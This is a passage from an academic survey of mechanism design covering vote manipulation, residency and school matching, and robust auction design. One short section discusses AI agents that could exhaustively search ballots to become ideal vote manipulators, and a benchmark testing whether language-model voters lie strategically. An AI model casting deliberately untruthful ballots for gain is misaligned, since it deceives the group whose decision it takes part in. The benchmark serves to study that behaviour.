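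Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022), in *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, explain geometrically why noise makes manipulation by small groups unlikely. Each profile corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the shares of voters who hold each ranking. Under nearly every standard rule, flat boundaries divide the space of these points into regions with different winners. A small group can change the winner only if the point lies very close to a boundary. If an adversary picks the profile and each voter's ranking then changes a little at random, the resulting point is unlikely to be that close. As the number of voters *n* grows, the probability that any group much smaller than √*n* can change the outcome tends to zero.

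The number of voters needed depends on the noise. The general bound of Flanigan and colleagues is proportional to 1/(√*n* *p*^(3/2)), where *p* is the smallest probability with which noise turns one ranking into any other. If *p* is ten times smaller, keeping the bound the same takes 1,000 times as many voters. Realistic noise should make *p* tiny, because people often swap two candidates they like about equally but hardly ever reverse their whole ranking.

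The Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, has this property. It multiplies the probability of a ranking by a number φ for each pair of candidates whose order has changed. With five candidates and φ = 1/2, a complete reversal has a probability of about one in 10,000. The general bound then becomes informative only at around a trillion voters, even ignoring a large constant.

Flanigan and colleagues derived better bounds for this model that differ by voting rule. The number of voters needed grows only polynomially with the number of candidates for the Borda count and for plurality, under which the candidate with the most first places wins, but it can grow exponentially for the veto rule. The veto rule counts only last places, so small changes elsewhere in the ranking don't affect it.

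These theorems support the old intuition that a single vote seldom matters in a large election. They are less reassuring for a committee of ten, or for an electorate in which a party can tell thousands of supporters how to vote. They also count a profile as manipulable whenever some voter could gain by lying, even if that voter doesn't know it.

### Neural networks as manipulators

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, asked how well a manipulator can do with limited information and limited computing capacity. They trained over 100,000 neural networks to vote in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates, under eight voting rules. The networks came in 26 sizes. Each network saw how much its own voter valued each candidate, together with one of six kinds of information about the electorate:

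- how many voters put each candidate first
- the order of the candidates by first places
- which candidate of each pair a majority prefers
- the size of each of those majorities
- the order of those majorities by size
- who would win if everyone voted honestly

None of these determines the full profile. With six candidates and 20 other voters there are about 7.5 × 10³⁸ possible profiles, even without distinguishing between voters, so a manipulator can't check every one that fits a poll.

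During training, Holliday and colleagues computed which rankings would have been best for the voter in each election and adjusted the network to choose one of them. The network could always choose an honest ballot. They then measured profit as the voter's expected gain over honest voting, divided by the difference in value between the voter's best and worst candidates. Suppose the best candidate is worth 1, the second-best 0.6 and the worst 0. A lie that makes the best candidate win instead of the second-best has a profit of 0.4. A lie that elects a worse candidate than honest voting would has a negative profit. For comparison, they calculated the average profit of an ideal manipulator, who knows every ballot and always submits the best possible one.

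Borda reportedly said that his method was "intended for only honest men", and the results from the networks support him. The Borda count was highly manipulable even by networks that knew only which candidate in each pair a majority preferred. Smaller networks could learn to manipulate it profitably than could do so with Stable Voting, a recent rule based on head-to-head majorities. Knowing the sizes of the majorities substantially increased the gains from manipulating the Borda count and one rule that falls back on it, but hardly at all for the other rules. First-place counts were much less useful. With six candidates, they let networks gain by manipulating plurality, and perhaps barely the Borda count, but no other rule.

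Under instant runoff, by contrast, an ideal manipulator gained more than under several of the other rules, but networks with limited information gained little. When they knew only who would win an honest vote, they achieved 30–40% of the ideal manipulator's profit. Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, also resisted the networks. Networks that knew the pairwise majorities did not gain much more under Minimax than under instant runoff, but their gains were a larger share of the ideal manipulator's profit because that profit was smaller.

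The difference between instant runoff and minimax matters if manipulators improve. Instant runoff's resistance depends on manipulators lacking information and skill, which better polls or software could give them. Minimax leaves a skilled manipulator less to gain. A designer who tested both rules only against weak manipulators might think them about equally safe.

An ideal manipulator's profit rises with the number of candidates, because there are more possible outcomes to choose among. But the share of that profit that networks could capture fell as the number of candidates rose from three to six, presumably because the problem became harder to learn. NP-hardness was a poor guide to which rules would resist manipulation. Manipulating Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores, is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow, yet networks learned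 to profit from it under two of the three models that Holliday and colleagues used to generate voters. Under the third model, in which voters and candidates are points on a plane and voters prefer nearby candidates, even the best networks could not profit against Nanson's rule or Minimax.

A worst-case measure can rank the rules quite differently. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) compares the gain from a lie with the gain from casting extra honest ballots. In the five-member committee, a second honest ballot from member 1 would only bring A level with B at 14 points each, so the lie is worth more than one extra vote. Among rules that treat all voters equally and allow any candidate to win, none has a lower worst-case value of a lie than the Borda count. Yet Borda is among the easiest rules for a small network to exploit, because that result measures the average profit from lies the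 network can find, rather than the most valuable lie in any profile. A designer who expects voters to use software to choose their ballots should give more weight to the average profit.

The networks have important limits as a model of such voters. Each faced only honest voters, and Holliday and colleagues did not study what happens when all voters strategize, or whether the learned lies made the group worse off. The networks were also small classifiers that had to produce a ranking in a single step. An AI agent that can write and run code doesn't have to learn the rule from examples. With six candidates and access to the other ballots, it can try all 720 possible rankings, which makes it an ideal manipulator.

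*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for testing whether an AI system would use that ability. Its 600 elections cover five rules, and the language model sees all the other voters' ballots. An exact program tries every possible ballot, so the benchmark can distinguish a model that votes honestly when a lie would help from one that tries to lie but miscalculates. It also counts lies in elections where no lie could help. Separate prompts instruct the model to vote sincerely, vote strategically, act as a good citizen or act as an expert. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have so far published the design and exact baselines, but no results for models.

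A voter that lies only to help its own candidate is closer to a proxy optimizer than to an adversary, so the amount an ideal manipulator could gain is a better guide to its behaviour than the worst outcome a false ballot could produce. A committee can reduce that gain by its choice of voting rule. It can also collect all ballots before revealing any, so that the voter lacks the information it needs for an exhaustive search. This may not be enough under the Borda count, because even a rough idea of who beats whom helps a manipulator considerably.

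## Hospital and school matching: two manipulable systems with opposite records

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns rules that pick one winner for everybody. Matching systems also turn rankings into an outcome, but they assign each participant a separate place, such as a hospital job or a school seat. The US system for placing new doctors and Boston's former system for assigning children to schools are both manipulable, so both fail the worst-case test. The US has placed doctors with roughly the same kind of system since 1951. Boston dropped its system in 2005, after economists showed how families were misreporting their preferences and who lost as a result.

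### Deferred acceptance

By the 1940s, American hospitals competing for new doctors typically signed contracts with them two years ahead. A central clearinghouse, the National Resident Matching Program, ended this by collecting rankings from both sides and using them to assign doctors to hospitals. Roth and Peranson (1999) note in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* that such clearinghouses succeed most often when their matchings are stable, meaning that no applicant and hospital would both prefer each other to the matches they got. Any such pair would have a reason to ignore the clearinghouse and make a private deal.

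The standard way to find a stable matching is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley first studied formally in 1962. Suppose three hospitals have one post each, and three applicants want them:

| Participant | True ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Ana | North, South, West |
| Ben | North, West, South |
| Cal | South, West, North |
| North | Cal, Ben, Ana |
| South | Ana, Cal, Ben |
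| West | Ben, Cal, Ana |

1. All three apply to their first choices. North prefers Ben to Ana, so it holds Ben's application and rejects Ana. South holds Cal's.
2. Ana applies to South, which prefers her to Cal and therefore drops him.
3. Cal applies to West, which has a vacancy. Nobody has another application to make, so the provisional places become final.

Ana gets South, Ben gets North and Cal gets West. This matching is stable because anyone who would rather be elsewhere has already applied there and lost to someone the hospital prefers. Gale and Shapley proved that when applicants make the proposals, each gets the best post they could have in any stable matching. Later work showed that no applicant can gain by submitting a false ranking under this procedure.

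A hospital can gain, though, by rejecting an acceptable applicant. If North lists only Cal, it rejects both Ana and Ben. Ana displaces Cal at South as before, but Ben now applies to West and keeps Cal from matching there. Cal then applies to North, which gets its first choice.

If hospitals make the offers instead, each hospital in this example gets its first choice, and Ben ends up at West. He can do better by listing only North. He then refuses West's offer, West makes an offer to Cal, Cal gives up North, and North makes Ben an offer. But the trick is risky. If Ana, who would otherwise get South, lists only North, she ends up with no post.

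In 1982 Alvin Roth proved in *The Economics of Matching* that any procedure that always produces a stable matching will, in some situation, give some participant a reason to lie. A designer can make honesty safe for applicants, but not for everyone if the matching must always be stable.

### How many doctors could have gained

In the mid-1990s, medical students' organizations complained that the residency match favoured hospitals and that applicants might be able to game it. Hospitals then made most of the offers in the algorithm. The clearinghouse commissioned Roth to design a version in which applicants propose. Roth and Peranson ran both versions on the rankings that applicants and hospital programs had submitted in 1987 and from 1993 to 1996.

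Roth and Peranson couldn't test every possible lie by over 20,000 people, so they used theory to narrow the search. In a simple market, any applicant who can gain by lying can gain just as much by truncating an honest list, as Ben did, so that it ends at a more preferred post. They therefore cut every applicant's list just above the post the applicant had received and ran the match again. Some applicants did better, and many ended up without a post. Roth and Peranson restored the full lists of those who hadn't improved, reran the match, and repeated this until the group with truncated lists stopped shrinking. They did the same for hospital programs. The final counts are upper limits, because some members of the group may have gained from other people's truncations rather than their own.

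| Year | Applicants | Could gain, old version | Could gain, new version | Programs | Could gain, old version | Could gain, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 12 | 0 | 3,170 | 15 | 27 |
| 1993 | 20,916 | 22 | 0 | 3,622 | 12 | 28 |
| 1994 | 22,353 | 13 | 2 | 3,662 | 15 | 27 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 16 | 2 | 3,745 | 23 | 36 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 11 | 9 | 3,758 | 14 | 18 |

Even under the old version, at most about one applicant in 1,000 could have gained. Fewer than 1% of programs could have gained by shortening their lists, and a closer check of the 1995 figures lowered the upper limit from 36 programs to 22. Never more than 44 programs could have gained by understating how many posts they had.

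The new version gives applicants slightly better matches, though it changed the results for only 14 to 21 applicants a year. Student groups argued that the difference might matter a great deal to those applicants, who might have to live in a different city, but little to the hospitals. The clearinghouse's board unanimously adopted the new version, which ran its first match in March 1998.

These experiments treated the submitted lists as honest, but participants who had already manipulated their lists as far as they could would also have had little left to gain. To test this explanation, Roth and Peranson simulated markets with known, random preferences. When more than 10,000 applicants each listed 15 posts, fewer than 0.1% got different posts depending on which side proposed. In a simple market with one post per hospital, only participants whose matches differ in this way can gain by lying,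 so the small figures in the real data are what honest lists would produce.

### Why a large market leaves little to gain

In simulations where every applicant ranked every post, the share of applicants whose post depended on which side proposed rose with the size of the market and exceeded 90% at 1,000 applicants. The share fell as the market grew only when applicants' lists stayed short. Real applicants list few programs because interviews take time and money.

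Immorlica and Mahdian, in *Marriage, Honesty, and Stability*, proved in 2005 that this pattern holds in general for one-to-one markets. One side may have any preferences at all, while each participant on the other side draws a random list of *k* names, where some names may be much more popular than others. As the market grows with *k* fixed, the expected share of participants with more than one possible stable partner falls to zero. When all names are equally popular, the expected number of such participants on each side is at most

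e^(*k*+1) + *k*².

The bound is about 430 people for lists of five, or 2% of a market of 20,000, but nearly nine million for lists of 15, so it is useless for the residency match. The theorem explains the direction of the effect, but the evidence that it is strong enough comes from the simulations and the real lists.

Hospital programs usually have several posts, which gives them more ways to manipulate. Kojima and Pathak (2009), in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets*, extended the result to this case, covering false rankings and understated capacities. In their analysis, a program that turns away an acceptable applicant starts a chain of applications and rejections, and it gains only if the chain leads a better applicant to apply to it, as happened when North rejected Ben. In a large market with short lists, many programs have vacancies, so the chain usually ends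 when a displaced applicant fills one.

But even when the share of programs that can gain by lying shrinks toward zero, an individual program can still have a substantial chance of gaining. Kojima and Pathak describe a market in which two institutions each have a one-in-three chance of being drawn as any applicant's first choice. However many other institutions join, one of the two has at least a 1-in-36 chance of being able to gain by lying. This example refuted an earlier claim by Immorlica and Mahdian that honesty is always close to an equilibrium in such markets. Kojima and Pathak proved that it is if no small group of institutions remains vastly more popular than the rest.

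Couples who want jobs near each other create another worst-case problem, because a market with couples may have no stable matching. About 4% of residency applicants took part as couples in the 1990s, yet the clearinghouse had found a stable matching every year since at least the mid-1970s. Kojima, Pathak and Roth later proved in *Matching with Couples* (2010) that a large market with relatively few couples and fairly short preference lists very probably has a stable matching.

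### How an honest family lost its second choice in Boston

Boston's old school assignment system was designed to give as many children as possible their first choice. Each school first considered only the children who had ranked it first, and admitted them in order of priority until it was full. The city set the priorities, which favoured children with a sibling at the school or a home within walking distance, and used a lottery to break ties. Schools with empty seats then considered children who had ranked them second, then third, and so on. Each round's admissions were final, unlike those in deferred acceptance.

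Suppose North, South and West are now schools with one seat each, and their rankings in the earlier table are the city's priorities. If all three families rank the schools honestly, Ben gets North and Cal gets South in the first round. Ana's second choice is South, where she has the highest priority, but Cal has already taken the seat, so she goes to West, her last choice. She could have had South by ranking it first, and under deferred acceptance she would have got it by ranking honestly.

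To manipulate the system this way, a family only needs to know which schools fill up in the first round. The city's guide for 2004 advised parents who wanted a better chance of their first choice to "consider choosing less popular schools". A parents' group recommended putting either an undersubscribed school first, or a popular school first and a safer one second. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) note in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* that both rules of thumb were also fairly common among participants in a laboratory experiment.

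Boston's school officials wanted proof that real families behaved like this, and gave the economists detailed records of choices and assignments. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found that some parents paid close attention to how many seats each school had, while others apparently did not. They couldn't observe anyone's true preferences, so they inferred strategic behaviour from patterns in the lists. Their evidence of harm is more direct, because many children who got none of the schools on their lists could have had one if their families had ranked the same schools in a different order.

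*Leveling the Playing Field*, by Pathak and Sönmez, models a city where some families always report honestly and others choose their best strategy. In equilibrium, honest families in effect lose their priority to strategic ones, as Ana lost hers to Cal. Every strategic family does at least as well in the best equilibrium of the Boston system as under deferred acceptance, so these families had a reason to defend the old system.

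A strategic family can also hurt an honest one. *Improving School Choice* (Wyndham, 2018) gives an example with three students in which the honest student gets their first choice if everyone is truthful. If one of the other two instead ranks their second choice first, the honest student gets their last choice, despite having the highest priority at their second-choice school.

Some honest families do better under the Boston system. In the first example, Cal's honest ranking got him South, whereas deferred acceptance would have sent him to West. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) studied large random markets in which many students share the same priority, as they did in Boston. Many honest students preferred the Boston system and many preferred deferred acceptance, and the same was true of strategic students. The fairness case against the Boston system is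 therefore strongest for families like Ana's, who have a high priority and don't know that they must use it in the first round.

In July 2005, Boston's School Committee voted unanimously for deferred acceptance with students proposing. Several British regions had already tried and abandoned priority systems similar to Boston's old one for placing doctors. The economists' proposal also let families list as many schools as they wished, rather than at most five. With a short limit, some families would again have had to think strategically about which schools to leave out.

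### Strategy-proofness in the large

Economists call a mechanism strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) proposes a weaker standard that separates the residency match from the Boston system. Suppose the other participants' reports are drawn independently from a probability distribution that gives every possible report a positive chance. A mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if, for any such distribution and any small amount ε, no lie improves a participant's expected outcome by more than ε once the market is big enough. An early version of the paper, *Strategyproofness for "Price Takers" as a Desideratum for Market Design*, distinguishes manipulations that persist as the market grows from those that vanish.

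The Boston system fails this test. Suppose 300 families want places at three schools with 100 seats each, and only a lottery determines priority. One family values the most popular school at 10, the second at 8 and the third at 0. If it ranks them honestly, it is one of 180 families that put the popular school first, while the other 120 put the second school first. Its chance of a seat at the popular school is 100/180, and if it misses out, the second school is already full, so honesty is worth about 5.56. If it puts the second school first, its chance of a seat there is 100/121, which is worth about 6.61, so it gains about 1.06 by lying. With 300,000 families and seats in the same proportions, the gain is about 1.11, so the incentive to lie does not shrink as the city grows.

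Azevedo and Budish explain the idea with prices. A shopper in a large market can't noticeably change the price of bread, so they gain nothing by pretending to want less of it. In a school system, the "price" of a seat is the priority or lottery number a student needs to get in. Under deferred acceptance, a student faces the same price at a school wherever they rank it. Under the Boston system, a student who ranks a school first faces a lower price than one who ranks it second, so families can gain by changing their lists even if they have no effect on prices.

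The criterion applies only to markets that are large enough, and a designer's market may be too small. The specialty match for thoracic surgeons had at most 200 applicants a year. In simulated markets of about that size, with ten interviews each, about 2% of applicants got different posts depending on who proposed. The real match had fewer such cases, with two applicants affected in each of two years and none in the other three. The criterion also assumes that each participant is too small to affect prices, which is wrong for Kojima and Pathak's two very popular institutions.

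Its assumption about information matters more if participants can get expert advice cheaply. A participant who knows only the distribution of other people's reports may gain nothing by lying, but may find a lie that helps them after seeing the actual reports. This is less of a worry for the residency match because Roth and Peranson's counts allow for perfect information. Software with access to every list in 1996 could have helped at most about nine applicants under the new version, if everyone else's list stayed the same.

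Perfect advice for hospitals might also do little damage. *On the Gale-Shapley Algorithm for Stable Matchings* (Bailey and Tovey, 2025) studies participants who lie only as much as they need to. In every equilibrium of its one-to-one model, the side that receives proposals gets its best stable matching, so strategic hospitals would completely undo the applicants' advantage, as North did in the example by listing only Cal. But if roughly the same holds for the residency match, only about 20 applicants a year would be affected, because the best stable matchings for the two sides are so similar. They are similar partly because applicants' lists are short. If automation made interviews cheap enough for applicants to list hundreds of programs, the two matchings could differ more and manipulation could become more worthwhile.

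In a system like Boston's, the effect of easily available advice depends on who uses it. *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (Çelebi, 2024) models families who start out honest and then respond each year to the previous year's admission cutoffs. After a finite number of years, the assignments become those of deferred acceptance. In the three-student example, this takes one correction, when a family in Ana's position learns to put South first. But families who never take the advice continue to lose their priority to those who do.

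A widely used adviser would also make it less safe to assume that families' reports are independent. If one program told thousands of families that the same school was undersubscribed last year, they might all rank it first and fill it. Under deferred acceptance with unlimited lists, the program could advise every family to rank the schools honestly, and the advice would be no worse for being shared.

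## Auctions for a seller who does not know the bidders

A matching clearinghouse can run deferred acceptance without knowing what applicants are likely to want, but a seller who wants to maximize auction revenue needs to know something about what bidders are likely to pay, because the best minimum price depends on it. In 1981 Roger Myerson worked out the best auction for a seller who knows the probability of each amount a bidder might be willing to pay. But if those probabilities change, the best auction can become one that nobody would hold, and economists have spent decades looking for designs that depend on them less.

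Suppose two people want a painting that is worthless to its seller. Each bidder's value, the most they would pay, is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1, independently of the other's. One of Myerson's optimal designs is a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2. The higher bidder wins if their bid is above 1/2, and pays the other bid or 1/2, whichever is higher. A winner's own bid doesn't affect the price, so both bidders do best by bidding their true values.

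Myerson assumed that bidders' values were independent partly because of a computer experiment, which *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Brooks and Du, 2025) recounts. In the late 1970s, he ran three small examples. In the first two, the bidders' values were correlated, and the seller could earn as much as if she knew them. In the third, the values were independent, and the seller earned less because she did not know them. Myerson built his theory on the third case.

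### Side bets

*Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2018) gives an example with correlated values. With probability 1/2, the two bidders' values are independent, as before. Otherwise, they are equal. Each bidder knows only their own value, not which case has arisen. The seller asks both bidders for their values and sells to the one who reports the higher value, at that price, tossing a coin if there is a tie. To take part, each bidder must also accept a side bet that pays them 1 if the two reports match and costs them 1 if they differ.

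An honest bidder wins the bet half the time, so he breaks even on the bet as well as on the painting. A liar's report has no chance of matching an honest one, so a liar is certain to lose 1, more than anyone could gain by getting the painting cheaply. The seller therefore collects the winner's full value, which averages 7/12, or about 0.58. A second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 would earn about 0.40.

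Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean are usually credited with showing in the 1980s that a seller can generally use such bets to take all the bidders' profit when their values are correlated. According to Carroll, they meant the result as a comment on how economists build models, and nobody proposed it as a practical auction.

Suppose the chance of equal values is really 45%, and the bidders know this. An honest bidder expects to lose 0.10 on the bet and make nothing on the painting, so nobody takes part and the seller earns nothing. If the chance is 55%, the seller pays out an average of 0.20 in bets and keeps about 0.38, slightly less than the ordinary auction would earn. A seller who feared errors of this size could make the bet smaller and pay bidders a little to take part. But the bet also depends on the exact form of the correlation. If the "equal" values really differ by a cent, honest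 reports never match, and every honest bidder loses the bet.

### What Wilson asked for

The side bets require the seller and both bidders to share the same probabilities. This must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In his 1987 survey, *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes*, Robert Wilson asked whether familiar trading rules such as sealed-bid auctions work well across a wide class of environments. He argued that theory would come close to reality only by repeatedly weakening its assumptions of common knowledge.

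Economists now speak of the "Wilson doctrine", which they often state as a demand for "detail-free" mechanisms, whose rules don't depend on particular probabilities or preferences. Carroll points out that this differs from Wilson's remark, which was about how to analyse a mechanism, not about what its rules may contain. Wilson told Carroll that he agreed with the doctrine in spirit but was surprised to be credited with it.

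One response was to model more of what participants might believe. Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, allow participants to hold any beliefs about each other's preferences, about each other's beliefs, and so on. They show that if the designer wants one particular outcome in each situation, a mechanism that works for all such beliefs must make honesty each participant's best policy, whatever the others' preferences turn out to be. This need not hold if several outcomes would be acceptable. In an example that Carroll adapts from their paper, one person picks one of three pairs of outcomes and a second person picks from that pair. The first person's best choice depends on what they expect the second to pick, but the designer gets an acceptable outcome whatever the first person expects.

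In 2007, Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely asked the same question about revenue. Their seller knows how the bidders' values are distributed but not what the bidders believe about each other, and judges each auction by its revenue under the worst possible beliefs. If the distribution satisfies a regularity condition, no auction does better by this measure than the best strategy-proof one. This gives sellers a reason to do without side bets even when values are correlated. The result depends on the condition, because Chung and Ely also found an irregular distribution where, whatever the bidders believe, some auction with side bets earns more. The worst beliefs are also odd, because bidders who started from the same prior and then learned different facts could never hold them.

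### One more bidder

A seller can also ask how much the missing knowledge is worth. Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, compare it with the value of one extra bidder. Take the two bidders for the painting, with independent values and a reserve price of 1/2:

- With probability 1/4, both values are below 1/2 and the seller earns nothing.
- With probability 1/2, exactly one value is above 1/2 and the seller earns 1/2.
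- With probability 1/4, both values are above 1/2 and the seller earns the lower one, which averages 2/3.

The expected revenue is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 2/3, or 5/12. With three bidders and no reserve price, the price is the second-highest of three values, which averages 1/2. The seller with three bidders earns more and doesn't need to know the distribution.

Bulow and Klemperer's proof uses the idea of marginal revenue from the theory of monopoly. A seller who offers the painting to one bidder at a price *v* sells with probability *q* = 1 − *v* and earns *q*(1 − *q*) on average. The marginal revenue is the rate at which this changes with *q*, which is 1 − 2*q*, or 2*v* − 1. In a second-price auction, the expected revenue equals the expected marginal revenue of the winner, counting zero if there is no sale. Writing *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ for the bidders' marginal revenues, the comparison is between

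E[max(*m*₁, *m*₂, 0)] and E[max(*m*₁, *m*₂, *m*₃)].

The third bidder's marginal revenue averages zero and is independent of the other two bidders' marginal revenues. Replacing a fixed zero with a number that averages zero can't reduce the average of the maximum, because the seller benefits when the number is high and can sell to one of the other bidders when it is low.

By the same argument, a seller earns more from *n* + 1 bidders with no reserve price than from *n* bidders with the best possible mechanism. This assumes that bidders are alike, that their information is independent, that a higher value always means a higher marginal revenue, and that every bidder is "serious", with a value at least as high as the seller's. If the third bidder for the painting is serious only with probability *p*, the extra bidder is worth more than the reserve price only if *p* is above 1/2. The result also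 fails if the seller can use side bets to take the bidders' whole profit, because the seller would then earn more from *n* bidders than from *n* + 1 in an ordinary auction.

Bulow and Klemperer's analysis implies that a board selling a company usually gains less from bargaining skilfully with one buyer than from having a second serious buyer. In 1993 Paramount agreed to sell itself to Viacom although it knew that QVC wanted to bid. The deal included a $100 million fee for Viacom if anyone else bought Paramount. The boards argued that shutting out other bidders had won a higher price than an auction would have. The Delaware courts sided with QVC, and Bulow and Klemperer's analysis supports that decision.

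The theorem is also useful when the number of bidders is fixed. The best auction for *n* − 1 bidders earns at least (*n* − 1)/*n* as much as the best auction for *n*, so an auction with *n* bidders and no reserve price earns at least that fraction of the maximum. With three bidders the guarantee is two-thirds, and for the painting the actual figure is about 94%. Computer scientists often judge mechanisms by such ratios, looking for the distribution under which a mechanism earns the smallest fraction of some benchmark. This combines the two kinds of analysis by averaging over the bidders' values within each distribution and taking the worst case over distributions.

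### The case for the worst case

Brooks and Du defend a more thorough kind of max-min design, in which the designer knows the probabilities of the facts that matter, such as how much oil lies under a field, but knows nothing about what the bidders have learned about them. They define a mechanism's guarantee as its lowest expected payoff over everything the bidders might know and every equilibrium they might reach. An information structure describes what each bidder knows, and its potential is the highest payoff that any mechanism could achieve if bidders had that information. No mechanism's guarantee can exceed any structure's potential. So if a designer finds a mechanism whose guarantee equals some structure's potential, no other mechanism can have a better guarantee.

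Brooks and Du expect this search to produce mechanisms that are simple and portable, meaning that they work outside the environment they were chosen for. When bidders know a great deal about each other, the seller can exploit that knowledge through bets, so the information that hurts the seller most tends to have a plainer structure. This was true in Myerson's three examples, where the hardest case for the seller also led to the most useful theory. A mechanism with a high guarantee is portable by definition because it does at least that well in every environment.

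Brooks and Du's main example is an auction for something worth the same to every bidder, such as an oil field, though each bidder estimates that value differently. Each bidder submits one number, and their chance of winning is proportional to it, though sometimes the seller keeps the field. In the hardest case for the seller, the bidders have independent signals and the field's value depends only on the sum of those signals. Brooks and Du don't consider this case especially exotic, and they count that in the design's favour. But bidders might not find the auction simple. Carroll describes its payment formulas as "rather involved", and sellers may find it hard to commit to a lottery with carefully calculated odds. If the goods are shares or bushels of wheat, the seller can divide them among the bidders instead of using a lottery.

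### The case against

Brooks and Du also give an example of what is wrong with max-min design. One mechanism pays the designer 1 in every environment. Another pays 2 in every environment except one, where it pays 0. The max-min rule selects the first, however unlikely the bad environment is. A designer with a prior would choose the second if the bad environment had a probability below 1/2.

How likely the seller's worst case is may depend on whether anyone gains from it. A second-price auction has an equilibrium in which one bidder bids very high and the others stay out, so the winner pays only the reserve price, or nothing if there isn't one. In a series of auctions, bidders can take turns winning. They profit from the seller's worst case even though they have no wish to harm the seller, so its frequency in past auctions may be a poor guide to how likely it is in future ones. Bulow and Klemperer's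 argument for dropping the reserve price assumes that bidders compete, and a reserve of 1/2 would at least limit the seller's loss if they didn't. Another defence is a small chance of a secret reserve price, which makes an honest bid strictly better than staying out. Brooks and Du think whether this works would depend on how much bidders care about small gains.

In other problems, the worst case is too bad to guide the designer. Suppose a car is worth either $0 or $300 to its owner, with equal probability, and $100 more to a buyer in either case. Both people know they would gain from a sale. If only the owner knows the car's value, they can still trade when it is worth $0 to the owner. But Brooks and Du construct a pattern of partial information under which practically no trade occurs, whatever the mechanism. Every mechanism therefore has a guarantee of zero, so the max-min rule can't rank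 them, just as worst-case analysis couldn't rank LRU and FIFO.

In voting or taxation, where a government can compel people to take part, the max-min rule gives an absurd answer. In the worst case, citizens know nothing relevant, so the government can do no better than choose the policy that looks best beforehand. Brooks and Du propose restricting the set of environments in such cases, for example by assuming that people know at least their own preferences. The designer then has to decide which environments are plausible, which the max-min approach was partly meant to avoid. Carroll is less troubled by the objection that real people seldom maximize their worst-case payoff, since they seldom have a complete prior either. He treats both the worst-case and prior-based approaches as simplified models that can yield useful insights.

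Another option is to minimize worst-case regret instead of maximizing worst-case payoff. Regret is the difference between what the designer gets and what they could have got if they had known the facts. Suppose a seller faces one buyer whose value could be anything from 0 to 1. No price guarantees any revenue, because the buyer's value might be zero. But a price of 1/2 limits regret to 1/2, and a random price does better. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, describe the solution that Dirk Bergemann and Karl Schlag found in 2008, which is to draw a price *p* between 1/*e* (about 0.37) and 1 with probability density 1/*p*. A buyer with a value *v* above 1/*e* then pays *v* − 1/*e* on average, so the expected regret is exactly 1/*e*. A buyer with a lower value never buys, but the regret is then only *v*, which is less than 1/*e*.

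### Guarantees that fail just outside their assumptions

A designer who can't settle on one prior may not be able to settle on an exact set of priors either. Ball and Kattwinkel show how much this can matter, using the example of a seller who knows only that the median buyer would pay $100. At a price of $100, at least half of buyers buy, so the seller is guaranteed an average of $50 per buyer, and no other pricing rule guarantees as much. But if the median is really $99.99, half of buyers might value the good at nothing and the other half at $99.99. Nobody would then buy at $100, and the seller would earn nothing.

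They call a guarantee robust if it still approximately holds for priors very close to the ones the designer considered, and they found that many published max-min designs fail this test. One is the regret-minimizing price for a seller who believes that the buyer's value is at least 1/2. The seller charges 1/2 about 31% of the time and more otherwise, which limits expected regret to about 0.35. But if the buyer's value is 0.49, the buyer never buys and the regret is 0.49. Other designs pass, including pricing rules based on the mean and spread of buyers' values, and Carroll's contracts that pay a worker a fixed share of output.

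The failures tend to occur when the worst prior puts positive probability on a few exact values. The best design for that prior is often simple, such as a single price, because the designer has fitted it to those values. So simplicity can be a sign of fragility, which weakens one of the arguments for max-min design. Ball and Kattwinkel's theorem about such priors doesn't apply to Brooks and Du's auction for the oil field, because the bidders' signals there vary continuously.

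Ordinary expected-revenue pricing can be just as fragile. In an example from Carroll, a seller thinks a buyer's value is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and so charges 2, for an expected revenue of 4/3. If the middle value is really 1.99, expected revenue falls to 2/3.

To repair this, Ball and Kattwinkel add every prior within a chosen distance of the original set and find the best guarantee over the larger set. One way to measure the distance is to multiply the probability that has to move by how far it moves. Suppose the seller who knows the median allows for a distance of $1, enough to lower the values of 10% of buyers by $10 each. Any price of $98 or more now guarantees nothing, because a distance of $1 is enough to lower the values of half of buyers from $100 to just below the price. At a price of $86, it is enough to do this for only one buyer in 14, so at least 43% of buyers still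 buy and the seller is guaranteed about $37, the best guarantee from a single price. This is well below $50, but it changes only gradually if the seller has misjudged the distance.

### Choosing among the safest designs

The max-min rule also ignores what the designer believes is likely. Several mechanisms often share the best guarantee, and some of them are never better than another and sometimes worse. In *Robust Procurement Design*, Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2026) propose that the designer shortlist all the mechanisms with the highest guarantee, then pick the one with the highest expected payoff under their own model of what is likely, even if they don't fully trust it.

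They apply this to a buyer, such as a government, that doesn't know a supplier's costs. Suppose *q* units are worth 10*q* − *q*²/2 to the buyer, so each extra unit is worth less than the last. The supplier's cost per unit is between 2 and 6, but only the supplier knows the exact figure. The buyer's best guess is that every cost in this range is equally likely.

If the buyer trusts this guess, the best approach is a menu of quantities and payments that David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out in 1982. A supplier with cost *c* provides 12 − 2*c* units, which ranges from eight units at the lowest cost to none at the highest. Buying so little from high-cost suppliers is wasteful, but it gives low-cost suppliers less reason to pretend their costs are high, so the buyer can pay them less. However, if nearly all suppliers turn out to have high costs, the buyer gets almost nothing.

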